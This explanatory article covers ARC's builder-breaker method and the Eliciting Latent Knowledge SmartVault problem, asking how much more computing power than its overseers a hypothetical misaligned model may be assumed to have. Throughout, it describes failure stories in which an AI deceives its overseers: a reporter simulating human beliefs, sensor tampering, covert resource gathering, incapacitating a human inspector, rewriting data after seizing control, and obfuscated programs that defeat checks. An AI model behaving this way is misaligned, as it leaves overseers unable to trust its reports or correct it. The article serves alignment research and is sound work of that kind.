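# How much more computing power than its overseers may a hypothetical misaligned AI be assumed to have?

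## What does it mean for a model to out-compute its overseers?

AI alignment researchers look for ways to train AI systems to do what their developers intend. Some of this work is purely theoretical. One researcher proposes a training method, and a critic describes a situation in which that method produces a model that misbehaves without anyone noticing. In many of these situations, the method fails because the model has more computing power than the people and tools that check it. Which methods researchers reject therefore depends partly on how large an advantage the critic may assume.

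The *overseer* here means the humans together with every tool, test and AI assistant they use to check a model. The *compute gap* is the ratio between how much of a given resource, such as time or memory, the model can use on a task and how much the overseer can use to check the model's work. If a model can take a million steps to devise a plan and the overseer can take a thousand to check it, the gap in time is a thousand, though there may be no gap in memory.

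### The builder-breaker exercise

The best-known version of the exercise comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe it as a game between a *builder*, who proposes a training method, and a *breaker*, who describes a case where the method fails. The essay *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* treats the game as cooperative because the players share a goal, and compares it to the ordinary method of philosophy.

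*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the running example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for humans to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system relies on a *predictor*, a trained model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system searches over many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage humans would rate best. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, can be rated as highly as one that stops a thief.

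Yet a predictor that correctly forecasts footage of a diamond after a theft must have represented the theft somewhere in its internal computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore attach a *reporter* to it, a component that reads that computation and answers questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The problem is how to train the reporter to answer honestly when humans cannot tell what happened.

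Each round of the game has five steps. The first round in the report goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training method: train the reporter on easy scenes, where a weak AI runs the vault and humans are sure of the right answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard scenes.
2. The breaker proposes a test case. The predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities), but their networks differ. The humans' network has a variable for where the diamond is. The predictor's might have one for what occupies each point in space.
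3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce. This is the *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's variables into the humans' variables and so reports what the model itself has worked out.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. This is the *human simulator*, which works out what a human would believe after watching the footage, and reports that.
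5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, by asking for more detail and looking for contradictions.

If the builder wins the argument in step five, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new method. There is a separate dispute about what makes a scenario plausible enough.

The two reporters give identical answers on the easy scenes, so the training data do not favour either. But if the humans mislabel even a few scenes, the data favour the human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes. The two reporters differ only on footage that would fool a person, which is the footage the vault's owners wanted a reporter for.

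To win, the breaker has to describe an answer that is plainly false and that the model could have recognised as false. A reporter that confirms that the diamond is present, attached to a predictor whose forecast depends on a fake diamond, meets that standard. In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, Cotra explained that the robber's technology could be beyond human comprehension as long as humans can understand the outcome, a missing diamond.

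### The overseer's side and its budget

The human simulator in that first round does not need an advantage in computing power. Computing power becomes important once the builder strengthens the overseer. The overseer includes the people who rate footage and answer training questions, any extra cameras and sensors, and the training procedure, which can penalise a reporter for being slow or complicated. It also includes tests that compare a reporter's answers across many scenes, and interpretability tools, which researchers use to read a model's internal computation directly.

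AI assistants also count as part of the overseer. Christiano and colleagues let the builder use them to speed up human science, so that people learn new facts about the world and can label scenes they would otherwise misjudge. Nobody knows how to train such assistants safely, but their report lets the builder assume the best case, in which the assistants do honest science as well as their abilities and resources allow. A breaker who compares a superhuman model with an unaided person therefore leaves out most of the overseer.

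The builder can't keep adding assistants until the gap closes, because they would take too much computation. ARC measures a safety scheme against the *unaligned benchmark*, the ordinary way of training the same model without the scheme. Formally, the benchmark consists of an architecture, a loss function (the score that training tries to reduce) and an optimisation algorithm. A scheme is *competitive* if it adds only a little computation to the benchmark's and the trained model runs in similar time and does about as well at its original task. Ideally, Christiano and colleagues add, the extra computation should grow more slowly than the benchmark's own. The standard is this strict because someone may deploy the unsafe version if the safe one is much more expensive.

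This budget gives the breaker a way to argue against relying on AI assistants. The predictor learned through gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. Assistants gain knowledge through something like science, in forms that people can follow, and may need far more computation to reach the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues compare a stronger successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. They think it very plausible that the explaining model would take much more computation to train. They offer this as an intuition and leave the builder room to reply that groups of people doing science can perhaps learn anything that gradient descent can. Under ARC's rules, the counterexample stands until somebody shows that they can, and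 nobody has yet.

### What "more powerful" can refer to

The AlphaFold comparison is about *training computation*, the work that goes into finding a model's parameters. *Computation per answer* is the work a finished model does on each question. One can partly make up for the other. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that extra computation per answer, if used well, can bring a small model level with a far bigger one on problems where the small model already has some success. An overseer with a weaker model can therefore make up part of a training gap by letting that model run for longer, though the finding does not extend to problems the weaker model never solves.

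*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes three ways to spend computation on an answer. Parallel methods generate many answers and then vote on or check them, sequential methods revise one answer repeatedly, and in a third group of methods the model adjusts the length of its own reasoning to the difficulty of the task.

Parallel methods increase *breadth of search*, the number of possibilities that a model examines. In one round of the SmartVault game, the builder has a trusted human run the vault and try to fool other humans. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer happens to think of only three others and sees nothing wrong. Labels from the operator would penalise a reporter that imitates this observer. The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates an observer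 who checks all hundred. This reporter avoids the penalty only because it checks more weaknesses, each of which a person could have thought of.

*Serial time* is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some problems, including mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, require such chains, and that parallel hardware cannot shorten them efficiently. An overseer may therefore be unable to replace one reviewer who has a thousand hours with a thousand reviewers who have an hour each.

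*Memory* is another separate resource. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) analyses masked diffusion models, which produce text by filling in many blanks at once, and treats their number of steps and the length of text they can work on as distinct resources. Such a model can decide whether a path connects two points in a network in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, while a model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time needs a number proportional to the size itself. For a network of a million points, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 steps compared with a million. A critic who calls one of these models "faster" needs to say whether that means fewer steps or less total work.

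The last item is *knowledge*, which is easy to mistake for computing power. Christiano and colleagues imagine a SmartVault that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. A human who thinks for longer with the same understanding of the world will not find the attack. More computation could in principle reveal the fact if it follows from data that both sides have, but no amount of computation will make up for data that only the model has seen.

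### Three grades of assumption

Critics and theorists differ in how much computation they grant the model, and three assumptions cover most of the literature.

The most generous assumption is an *unbounded model*, which can carry out any computation, however long. It can try every key to a code and every possible proof of a given length. It still does not know everything, such as the result of a coin that someone tosses in private.

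A model limited to *polynomial time* can run only computations whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Computer scientists use this as the formal stand-in for "feasible". For an input of 100 symbols, a procedure that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The limit rules out brute-force search on large inputs, but it still allows a large gap between the model and its overseer. If the model takes n³ steps and the overseer takes n, the model takes ten thousand times as many steps on that input, and the ratio grows with the size of the input.

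Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use both of these assumptions in *How to Avoid Debate*. They study a powerful but untrusted *prover*, representing the AI model, which tries to convince a much weaker *verifier*, representing the human. Some of their protocols are sound against a prover with unbounded computing power, meaning that they catch it if it cheats, and others are sound only against a prover limited to polynomial time. They model human judgment as an *oracle*, a source of answers that a procedure can query but not look inside. They count these queries separately from the verifier's running time, which makes human attention another resource the overseer can run short of. In their example, a language model writes a long legal contract, and paying a person to read every passage to produce one training label would cost too much.

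The most restrictive assumption is that the model's computing power is *comparable* to that of the overseer's own AI. This assumption is common in work on debate, where two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues reject the original debate proposal's assumption of unbounded computation as too strong. They design a protocol in which an honest debater needs roughly as much computation as its opponent, though the human judge remains far weaker than either. Chen and colleagues object that it may also be unrealistic to assume two AI systems have equal ability.

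A scheme that copes with an unbounded model may still fail under the other two assumptions if it also relies on an honest AI, because the honest AI loses its unlimited computation as well. A scheme that involves only a single untrusted model doesn't have this problem, since a guarantee against every possible cheat covers those a weaker model could find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the problem arose for debate. The first protocol, from 2018, worked for unbounded debaters. In 2020 Beth Barnes pointed out that it would fail for debaters that are equally powerful but bounded, because a dishonest one can build an *obfuscated argument*, whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate.

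The SmartVault game in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is closest to the polynomial-time assumption, although the paper does not use the term. In the round with the hundred software weaknesses, the paper first imagines a reporter that reasons perfectly within the humans' picture of the world. Because perfect inference is computationally intractable, it then replaces this reporter with one that reasons as well as it can. Its extreme example is an encrypted message, which it expects an AI to be unable to read without the key.

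### Two reasons why a signal is hard to fake

Like that example, many safety schemes rely on a limit to what computation can do. A *hard-to-fake signal* is evidence that a scheme or a model relies on because producing a false copy seems infeasible. Faking it may be infeasible because it takes too much computation or because it requires missing information, and a model with unbounded computing power would overcome only the first obstacle.

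Multiplying two primes can take far less computation than recovering them from their product. Anyone can multiply 53 and 61 on paper and get 3,233. The simplest way to recover the two primes is to divide 3,233 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, which succeeds at the sixteenth prime, 53. With primes of 300 digits each, a computer still multiplies in a fraction of a second, but this search would take more divisions than there are atoms in the visible universe. Faster methods exist, though no published one runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. Someone who presents the two primes has therefore almost certainly known them from the start. A breaker can exploit this with a model that behaves well until its input contains factors that its overseers could not have found.

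This kind of barrier can separate two parties with the same computing power. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person who writes a text and encrypts it. An identical person who sees only the encrypted version would need exponential time to recover the text, which the writer knew from the start. A model with unbounded computing power would still recover it, by trying every key.

The amount of computing needed to break a code is also assumed rather than proved. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, noted that cryptographers had only a few candidates for functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, factoring among them, and that much would collapse if these proved easy to reverse. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses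 in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods, and the newer post-quantum standards are unaffected. Because the weaknesses had always been there, some of these codes had always taken less computing to attack than their users supposed.

Missing information gives a different type of protection. A *one-time pad* encrypts a message with a random secret key of the same length, used only once, by flipping each message bit where the key has a 1. With the key 0110, the message 1011 becomes 1101. An unbounded model that intercepts 1101 can try all sixteen keys, but each key gives a different one of the sixteen possible messages, so 1101 gives no evidence about which was sent. If every message was equally likely beforehand, the model has a one in sixteen chance of stating the right one. For a hundred-bit message, the chance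 is one in 2¹⁰⁰, however long the model computes.

Ben-Or and colleagues obtained the same protection by keeping two parties apart. They compare their method to questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The suspects may be computationally unbounded and may have prepared a joint alibi, but neither can hear what the interrogator asks the other. In one of their protocols the suspects share a list of random numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and the first suspect must commit to a secret bit that the second will later reveal:

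- The interrogator tosses a coin and tells only the first suspect the result. On heads, the first suspect adds the secret bit to the next number on the list. On tails, the suspect first swaps 1 and 2, and then adds the bit. Either way the suspect reports the total, counting 3 as 0.
- Later the second suspect states the number from the list, and the interrogator, who knows the coin toss and the total, works out the bit.

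Suppose the number is 1 and the secret bit is 0, and the second suspect wants to pass the bit off as 1. If the coin came up heads, the total was 1 and the suspect must state 0. If it came up tails, the total was 2 and the suspect must state 2. The wrong answer exposes the lie because it gives the interrogator a result that is not a bit. The second suspect doesn't know how the coin fell, so the lie fails half the time. Over twenty repetitions, the chance of escaping is about one in a million.

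Unlimited computation does not improve those odds, because nothing the second suspect has seen depends on the coin. The protection depends instead on the interrogator physically preventing the suspects from exchanging messages once the questioning starts.

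## When may a critic assume a model with far more computing power?

Under ARC's rules, a breaker may give the model as much computing power as a failure story needs, as long as the story is consistent with itself and with what is known about the world. The breaker need not show that such a model is likely. Christiano (2021) set out this standard in *My research methodology*, before the SmartVault report used it, and discussed with readers how strictly to apply it.

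### Plausible, not likely

The post is about what Christiano calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. A training method fails the test if anyone can tell a plausible story in which it produces such an AI, or in which it is too inefficient to compete with ordinary training. In one of the post's stories, an AI chooses plans by their predicted camera footage, as the SmartVault's AI does. It covertly gathers resources and uses them to stage convincing fake scenes for the cameras. Christiano thought this pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain, and possibly a long way off. The method failed regardless of that estimate, because the story fitted everything he knew about the world, which meant the method could not handle the worst plausible case.

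Christiano and colleagues treat the Bayes nets in the SmartVault game the same way. They expect real models to reason in messier ways, but a predictor that uses a Bayes net is logically consistent and physically possible, so a training method has to work on it, however improbable it is. In *My research methodology*, Christiano defends such simple models by arguing that powerful networks will probably take some steps that resemble logical deduction or Bayesian updating, so a method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complicated reasoning.

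The breaker has to produce a story, and the builder then has to find the fault in it, usually by asking for detail. In the camera story, the breaker might add that the model changes some configuration files, which opens a security hole that nobody understands, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. A fuller version might specify the planning algorithm and the share of the training budget that goes to human ratings, say 10 percent. Each added detail may expose a contradiction. Many of these contradictions concern computing power, because a detailed story has to include what the model works out and when.

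These rules exclude some stories. Christiano and colleagues set aside a reporter that answers "banana" if the year is 2022 and correctly otherwise, because they expect realistic regularisation (adjustments to training that favour simpler models) to get rid of it. *My research methodology* also excludes stories that depend on the model being too weak, for instance unable to speak a natural language or to understand roughly what people want. The rules therefore set a minimum for the model's ability, but no maximum beyond what logic and physics allow.

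A builder who finds a story far-fetched but cannot find a contradiction in it can also propose an assumption about the world that would rule the story out. Christiano's example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategies an unaligned AI would use to gain influence. Once the players adopt an assumption, they discard every story that violates it. They could adopt a tighter limit on the model's computing power in the same way, if someone states and defends it as an assumption.

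### A model that simulates its own computer

One of Christiano's own failure stories turned out to require an impossible computation. The story described how *imitative generalisation*, a proposed training method, could fail. The method searches for a model that people can understand and use to make predictions themselves, whereas gradient descent normally searches for any model that predicts the data, understandable or not. Imitative generalisation scores each candidate by how well people's predictions fit the data and by how probable people found the candidate beforehand.

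The story in *My research methodology* goes as follows:

1. The AI learns physics at the level of atoms, and predicts what people will do by simulating the atoms they consist of.
2. The computer that stores the video data is part of the simulated world, so the AI can read the data straight off the simulated computer. It never has to learn which atoms make up a person or a diamond.
3. A model that lets people predict the same video must contain all these low-level facts. An extra fact that links atoms to diamonds makes the model less probable beforehand and its predictions no better.

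The search therefore leaves the linking facts out. If people give such a fact a prior probability of one in a thousand, including it lowers the candidate's score by about ten bits with no offsetting gain. People end up with a model that predicts the video very well but does not help them find out whether the diamond is still there.

Christiano then noticed that the simulation has to include the computer running it, which is impossible. A computer uses many atoms to store each bit, so it has too little memory to record the state of all its own atoms. Extra computing power does not help, because a bigger computer has more atoms to simulate.

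In Christiano's repaired story, the AI has to reason about some parts of the world in an approximate, high-level way, but its model can still be lower-level than anything people are used to. More realistically, he added, the model could be simpler than atomic physics and merely alien. The facts that link such a model to human concepts still lower its score without improving its predictions, so imitative generalisation fails as before. Christiano concluded that this version could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the method. The objection about computing power had ruled out only one description of the model. To defend the method with that objection, a builder would have to show that every version of the story needs the impossible computation.

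### A reporter that reasons perfectly

The second case is the bad reporter from the round with the hundred software weaknesses. The breaker first imagined this reporter as a perfect reasoner that would use the footage and the actions to calculate the exact probability of every combination of facts in the humans' picture of the world.

Drawing a random example from a Bayes net is easy, because you start with the causes and work down to their effects. Reasoning from an observation back to its causes can be very hard, because it means finding the best of all possible explanations, and a network of only 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰ combinations of values. Christiano and colleagues therefore settled for a reporter that reasons as well as it can.

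The weaker reporter defeats the training method just as well. Suppose the operator hacks the camera through weakness number 9. There are two possibilities:

- The predictor forecasts the footage correctly. It must then have recognised weakness 9, and a reporter that searches as well as it can should recognise it too. The bad reporter gives the right answer.
- The predictor misses weakness 9. The bad reporter may then answer wrongly, but so will the direct translator, which can only pass on what the predictor has worked out.

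The labels do not favour the direct translator in either case. The bad reporter needs about as much search ability as the predictor already has, so the breaker could drop the assumption of perfect inference without losing the round. The argument assumes no limit on the reporter's computing time, and ARC analyses such limits separately.

### Gradient descent against science

The third case depends on how much computing power the overseer has. In it, the breaker objects that AI assistants doing science may need far more computation than gradient descent does to match the predictor's knowledge.

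Christiano and colleagues write that either gradient descent or science could be the more efficient way to acquire any given kind of knowledge. They suggest that science might do better if the predictor understood the world through a deeper physics, such as vibrating strings, because people could probably track how the new structures give rise to the familiar ones. But the breaker only has to point to one kind of knowledge, relevant to tampering, that gradient descent acquires more efficiently.

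A footnote to the SmartVault report gives the builder a possible rebuttal, that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, and explains why it is difficult to establish. The builder could ask whether people could learn a particular feature of the world by running some experiment or studying some data, and then ask about other methods. The breaker can answer "no" every time, and it is unclear how the builder would catch the breaker in a contradiction. A general argument might succeed where these separate questions fail, but since the objection is that science would take too many resources, the argument would have to show more than that science succeeds eventually.

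This story has the least support of the three. The limits on self-simulation and perfect inference have clear reasons behind them, but the claim about science rests on an intuition about protein-folding models and on the rule that a story stands until somebody refutes it. If the breaker had to support the claim with an example of knowledge that gradient descent acquires more efficiently than science does, the intuition alone would not win the round.

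*My research methodology* contains an earlier argument with a more specific mechanism. During training, an AI finds its picture of the world by searching through many candidates. This search is far more complex than anything the finished AI can do while answering a question, and its intermediate results are too numerous and complicated to store in the AI's parameters. An assistant therefore can't repeat the search or remember it, and there seems to be no way to split the work among several assistants. In this version the assistant may be as large as the model it checks, because the gap is between the computation used in training and the computation available for each answer.

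In the SmartVault game, the builder next proposed letting people use gradient descent too, through imitative generalisation, with as much computation as the unaligned benchmark needs for training. If that worked, it would close the gap between science and gradient descent. The breaker then changed the story so that the best model the search finds may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People who adopt such a model cannot use it to label the footage.

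Christiano and colleagues think this leaves the question open, because understanding a model may take much less work than finding it. They imagine aliens giving humanity the code of a simulation in which it lives. Discovering the code's rules might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years, but matching them to everyday objects might take only a few years. They want the builder to describe a procedure by which people would recognise the correct match. They do not expect anyone to have time to carry it out, but a team should be able to complete it given enough time.

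### A budget for one side only

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public with a contest for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) required a proposal to work in a world that combined nine difficult features, or to include an argument that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with one another. In that world, a limited computational budget for training the AI assistants restricts how much they can help, while the predictor's Bayes net and the amount of computation needed to translate it into human terms are arbitrarily large. ARC expected that people could eventually understand the missing facts with enough time or AI assistance, but not within the budget.

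The builder's scheme must be competitive, which limits the computation it may add to a share of what the benchmark uses, so a larger model brings a larger budget. Suppose that training the benchmark takes C steps and that a competitive scheme may add a tenth of that. If science always needs 100 times as much computation as gradient descent, the overseer falls short by a factor of 1,000, whatever the size of the model. If the computation needed for science instead grows as C to the power 1.2, the shortfall grows with the model. At 10²⁰ training steps, the overseer needs 10²⁴ steps and has 10¹⁹, a shortfall of a factor of 100,000. At 10²⁵ training steps, the factor is a million. These figures are only an illustration, and ARC offers no estimate of the true ratio.

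Christiano and colleagues' ideal is for the extra computation to grow more slowly than the benchmark's own, which makes the builder's position harder. If the overseer's computation grew as the square root of C, the overseer could take one step for every ten billion of the model's when the model takes 10²⁰ steps, and one for every trillion when it takes 10²⁴. The breaker has no corresponding limit and can assume a larger predictor without using more computation, since the predictor is hypothetical.

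The same requirement affects which parts of the system the builder can change. If training a reporter takes a tenth as much computing power as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's share raises the total by only about 9 percent. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts is much riskier, because its forecasts may get worse, and a competitive scheme has to do about as well as the benchmark at the original task.

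The builder might still fail even with an unlimited budget. When a commenter asked whether removing the limit would solve the problem, ARC guessed that improving human understanding would still not be enough, at least not without a lot more work. However, the failure would be less obvious and the counterexamples stranger.

### Arbitrarily large is not unbounded

An arbitrarily large model has a definite size, which the breaker may choose after seeing the builder's scheme. An unbounded model has no limit.

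The difference matters for a scheme that relies on a secret key. Trying every key of n bits takes 2ⁿ attempts. A model that can make 2¹⁰⁰ attempts has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding a 120-bit key, and if the breaker doubles the number of attempts, the builder can restore those odds by adding one bit. An overseer who can match the key's length to the model's size is therefore safe from exhaustive search by any finite model, but not by an unbounded one, which can search through keys of every length.

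The builder may have to fix the key length in advance, say at 256 bits. Mathematically, the breaker could then choose a finite model large enough to try all 10⁷⁷ keys. But ARC also requires the story to be physically possible, and a machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10⁴¹ times the age of the universe to try them all.

ARC normally assumes finite models. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor whose physics moves further from the human picture, from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields, with translation becoming more complicated at each step. They add that the example could not continue indefinitely, because the physical world has finite complexity, though other mismatches might also complicate translation. When they discuss how much computation translation needs, they use a network with 10¹³ nodes. They sometimes imagine a predictor that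 lists every possible world, or a planner that tries every sequence of actions, but they present these as simplifications and suggest approximate methods as more realistic. A breaker whose story works only if the model actually performs an exhaustive search has assumed more computing power than the rules allow.

A finite model can still be large enough to defeat a scheme that works only up to a certain size. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a method that works on simple predictors with up to a billion parameters. Because real models are messy, the method might keep working on them up to a trillion parameters. The researchers regard this as only a delay, because they want methods that work however far developers scale up their models.

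### How compelling does a story have to be?

In the comments on *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to go back to looking for a new algorithm. Shah's example was iterated amplification, a method that trains AI assistants to help people evaluate what an AI does. Several people had pointed out early on that translating between two languages was a hard case for this method if each person involved knew only one of them. Christiano's later argument about searches too large to repeat or remember seemed to Shah a clearer and more general version of the same objection, and Shah asked what had changed to make it enough to send Christiano back to looking for a new algorithm.

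Christiano replied that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible" and that the bar is therefore pretty low. Christiano had always been able to tell a story about how iterated amplification might fail, but had changed views on what a solution would look like. Until mid-2017, Christiano thought something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018, Christiano thought it needed fundamental new ingredients. A plausible failure story thus shows that a method is not yet a solution, but researchers may still have reason to develop it further.

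Another commenter asked whether "plausible" was stricter than "logically and physically possible". Christiano replied that plausibility is a spectrum and doesn't need a firm line. He thought the most plausible remaining failure could become less plausible over the years, and the aim was to reach a point where it was obviously completely implausible.

Shah remained unsure how to apply the method. One generic story seems to fit every proposal: the developers overlooked some circumstance, the model learned a rule that fails in it, and disaster follows. Christiano accepted this as a starting point, but then asked what the rule and the circumstance were and why together they led to disaster. The players can ask for more detail only a limited number of times, because nobody can specify a model's billion parameters one by one. Eventually they have to judge whether the remaining details could be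 filled in. Shah did not yet feel able to reproduce Christiano's judgments, but did not mean this as a criticism of the method. A breaker who says only that the model has more computing power than its overseers has added little to the generic story. The breaker still has to explain what the model computes, from what information, and why the overseer cannot do the same or check the result.

In the contest, other people submitted proposals under these rules, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) admitted were not fully precise. ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that forced the breaker to add something new to the test case, and could also give smaller or larger sums for other contributions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. It had also offered $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered and that either looked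 sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break, but no award reached that amount.

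## How does extra computing power defeat checks that should favour honesty?

Because the direct translator and the human simulator can give the same answers in training, several proposals in the SmartVault game try to make the simulator more expensive. The builder adds a penalty to the training score, so that training looks for the reporter with the lowest value of

errors on the training questions + λ × penalty,

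where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters make the same number of errors, and training should settle on the one with the lower penalty.

The breaker usually responds by making the predictor larger. The simulator needs the same resources whatever the predictor's size, because they depend on how humans understand the world. The translator has to translate the predictor, so it tends to need more resources as the predictor grows. With a large enough predictor, the honest translator can need more resources than the simulator.

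### Sensors that watch one another

Adding sensors is the most obvious way to make deception harder. If ten cameras film the vault and each other, a thief has to fool all ten at once. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan may defeat them all, and the owners would be in an arms race with the AI that guards their diamond. A person who visits the vault to check is in effect another sensor. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself.

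The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* covers some cleverer arrangements, including one in which the trainers install a second set of sensors that the predictor never has to predict, and show those readings only to the people who label the scenes. The breaker then describes a simulator that predicts the readings of all the sensors and works out what a person would conclude from them. This may take little more computation than before, because the AI might notice the extra sensors or guess their positions from the trainers' past behaviour. If it is unsure whether a sensor exists, it can include that sensor's reading anyway.

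Some tampering might escape every possible sensor. In the post's example, tiny machines have replaced the objects in the room with copies that look the same from outside. If somebody breaks an egg, the machines imitate the sound of the shell cracking and make a yolk in time.

Another proposal asks a second AI to design an experiment that would expose tampering. Since an experiment could itself tamper with the sensors, the overseers measure how few steps it takes to produce suspicious evidence, and distrust a vault where very few are enough. This test can fail if the model puts more work into its deception. Suppose that tampering for 10N + 100 steps creates a scene that takes N steps to undo. Exposing 200 steps of tampering then takes 10 steps, but exposing 2,100 steps of tampering takes 200. Someone could create suspicious evidence in an untouched vault in little more than 100 steps, so the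 heavily tampered vault looks less suspicious than the untouched one. The post claims that such failures are possible, but does not estimate how likely they are.

The Alignment Research Center later reconsidered making sensors so robust that tampering with them is harder than protecting the diamond. Its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives several reasons for hope. Other AI systems can help design the sensors, so the important gap is between the AI planning the tampering and all other AI, rather than between AI and people. Overseers can also search the recordings for anything odd and apply a very cautious standard. Many tampering plans require the AI to build or recruit an outside helper, which overseers can look for.

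ARC still had two reservations. First, the predictor may treat a "sensor reading" as whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre, in which case an AI that seized control could rewrite the readings afterwards. Second, even if the sensors stayed secure, people would depend on highly capable systems that would tamper with them if they could, and that fail only because the defenders are physically stronger.

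### A penalty on complexity

The simulator needs a complete model of how people reason in order to imitate a person's answers. The translator only needs to know how the predictor represents each human concept. A penalty on complexity, such as one on the size of the reporter's parameters, might therefore favour the translator. The builder can increase this advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator then needs to know how the predictor represents only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs the complete model of human reasoning.

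Christiano and colleagues test this idea in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to three fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, but the imaginary people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They explain the changing counts by assuming that objects exist, such as one that moves diagonally at a constant speed.

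The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores a description of how the objects behave, which grows more slowly. A pattern of a million cells can take a million bits to write out, but one sentence is still enough to say that the object moves diagonally. Once the objects contain enough cells, the simulator is smaller than the translator, and the penalty favours it.

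The builder can respond by measuring the combined description length of the predictor and the reporter. A translator works like a dictionary between the predictor's variables and human concepts. Someone who already knows the human concepts can learn a lot about the predictor from this dictionary, so it can shorten the predictor's description. The simulator reveals much less, because it works with any predictor that represents the videos in the same way. The builder therefore penalises reporters that work with many different predictors.

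The breaker's counterexample is a simulator that stores a description of the correct predictor. Before answering, it spot-checks the predictor it is attached to against this description and gives nonsense answers if they don't match, so it works with only one predictor. The check takes little computation. Storing the description would take a lot of space if the predictor were complicated, but a few physical laws can govern any number of atoms. A predictor based on such laws could have a short description and still take an enormous amount of computation to run.

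Christiano and colleagues wrote that this counterexample did not completely settle the question, because a predictor also needs the starting arrangement of the atoms, including the ones that make up people, and this takes a long description. They doubted that this complication would rescue the penalty. The rules of the Alignment Research Center's contest nevertheless let the breaker assume that even a very large predictor has a short description.

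Some contestants tried to recognise the simulator by how easily someone could turn it into a general predictor of human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* counters this check with an obfuscated simulator, a scrambled program that gives the same answers but can't feasibly be adapted to another task. If the plain simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, the scrambled one can be too. The overseers' limited computing power protects this dishonest reporter, because with enough computation they could work out what the program does.

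### A penalty on computation time

The simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning about the footage for every question, while the translator may only have to look up what the predictor has already computed. So a penalty on running time should favour the translator, at least when the predictor is small.

As an invented example, suppose simulating the human takes 10⁹ steps per question, whatever the predictor's size. Suppose also that translation takes N/1,000 steps for a predictor with N nodes, because each answer depends on a thousandth of the nodes and reading each node takes one step.

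| Nodes in the predictor | Steps for the translator | Steps for the simulator | Cheaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | Translator, by a factor of 100 |
| 10¹² | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | Neither |
| 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | Simulator, by a factor of 10 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹² | 10⁹ | Simulator, by a factor of 1,000 |

The ranking flips in the simulator's favour when the predictor reaches 10¹² nodes. Raising λ does not change this threshold, and for larger predictors it strengthens the preference for the simulator. Making translation a hundred times more efficient raises the threshold to 10¹⁴ nodes, but the breaker can then choose a larger predictor.

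The builder can object that the amount of computation the simulator needs isn't constant. The simulator from the round with the hundred software weaknesses reasons as well as it can, and harder questions require more reasoning. The translator may be able to reuse the reasoning the predictor already did about the scene to forecast the footage. Suppose the training questions become harder as the predictor grows, so that the simulator needs N/100 steps per question. The translator then needs a tenth as many steps as the simulator at every size.

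Christiano and colleagues reply that the training questions may never be hard enough. The simulator only has to answer the questions the trainers ask. Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, the simulator needs 10⁹ steps for an easy question and 10¹¹ for a hard one, and the translator needs 10¹⁰ for either. The penalty then favours the translator only if more than one question in eleven is hard.

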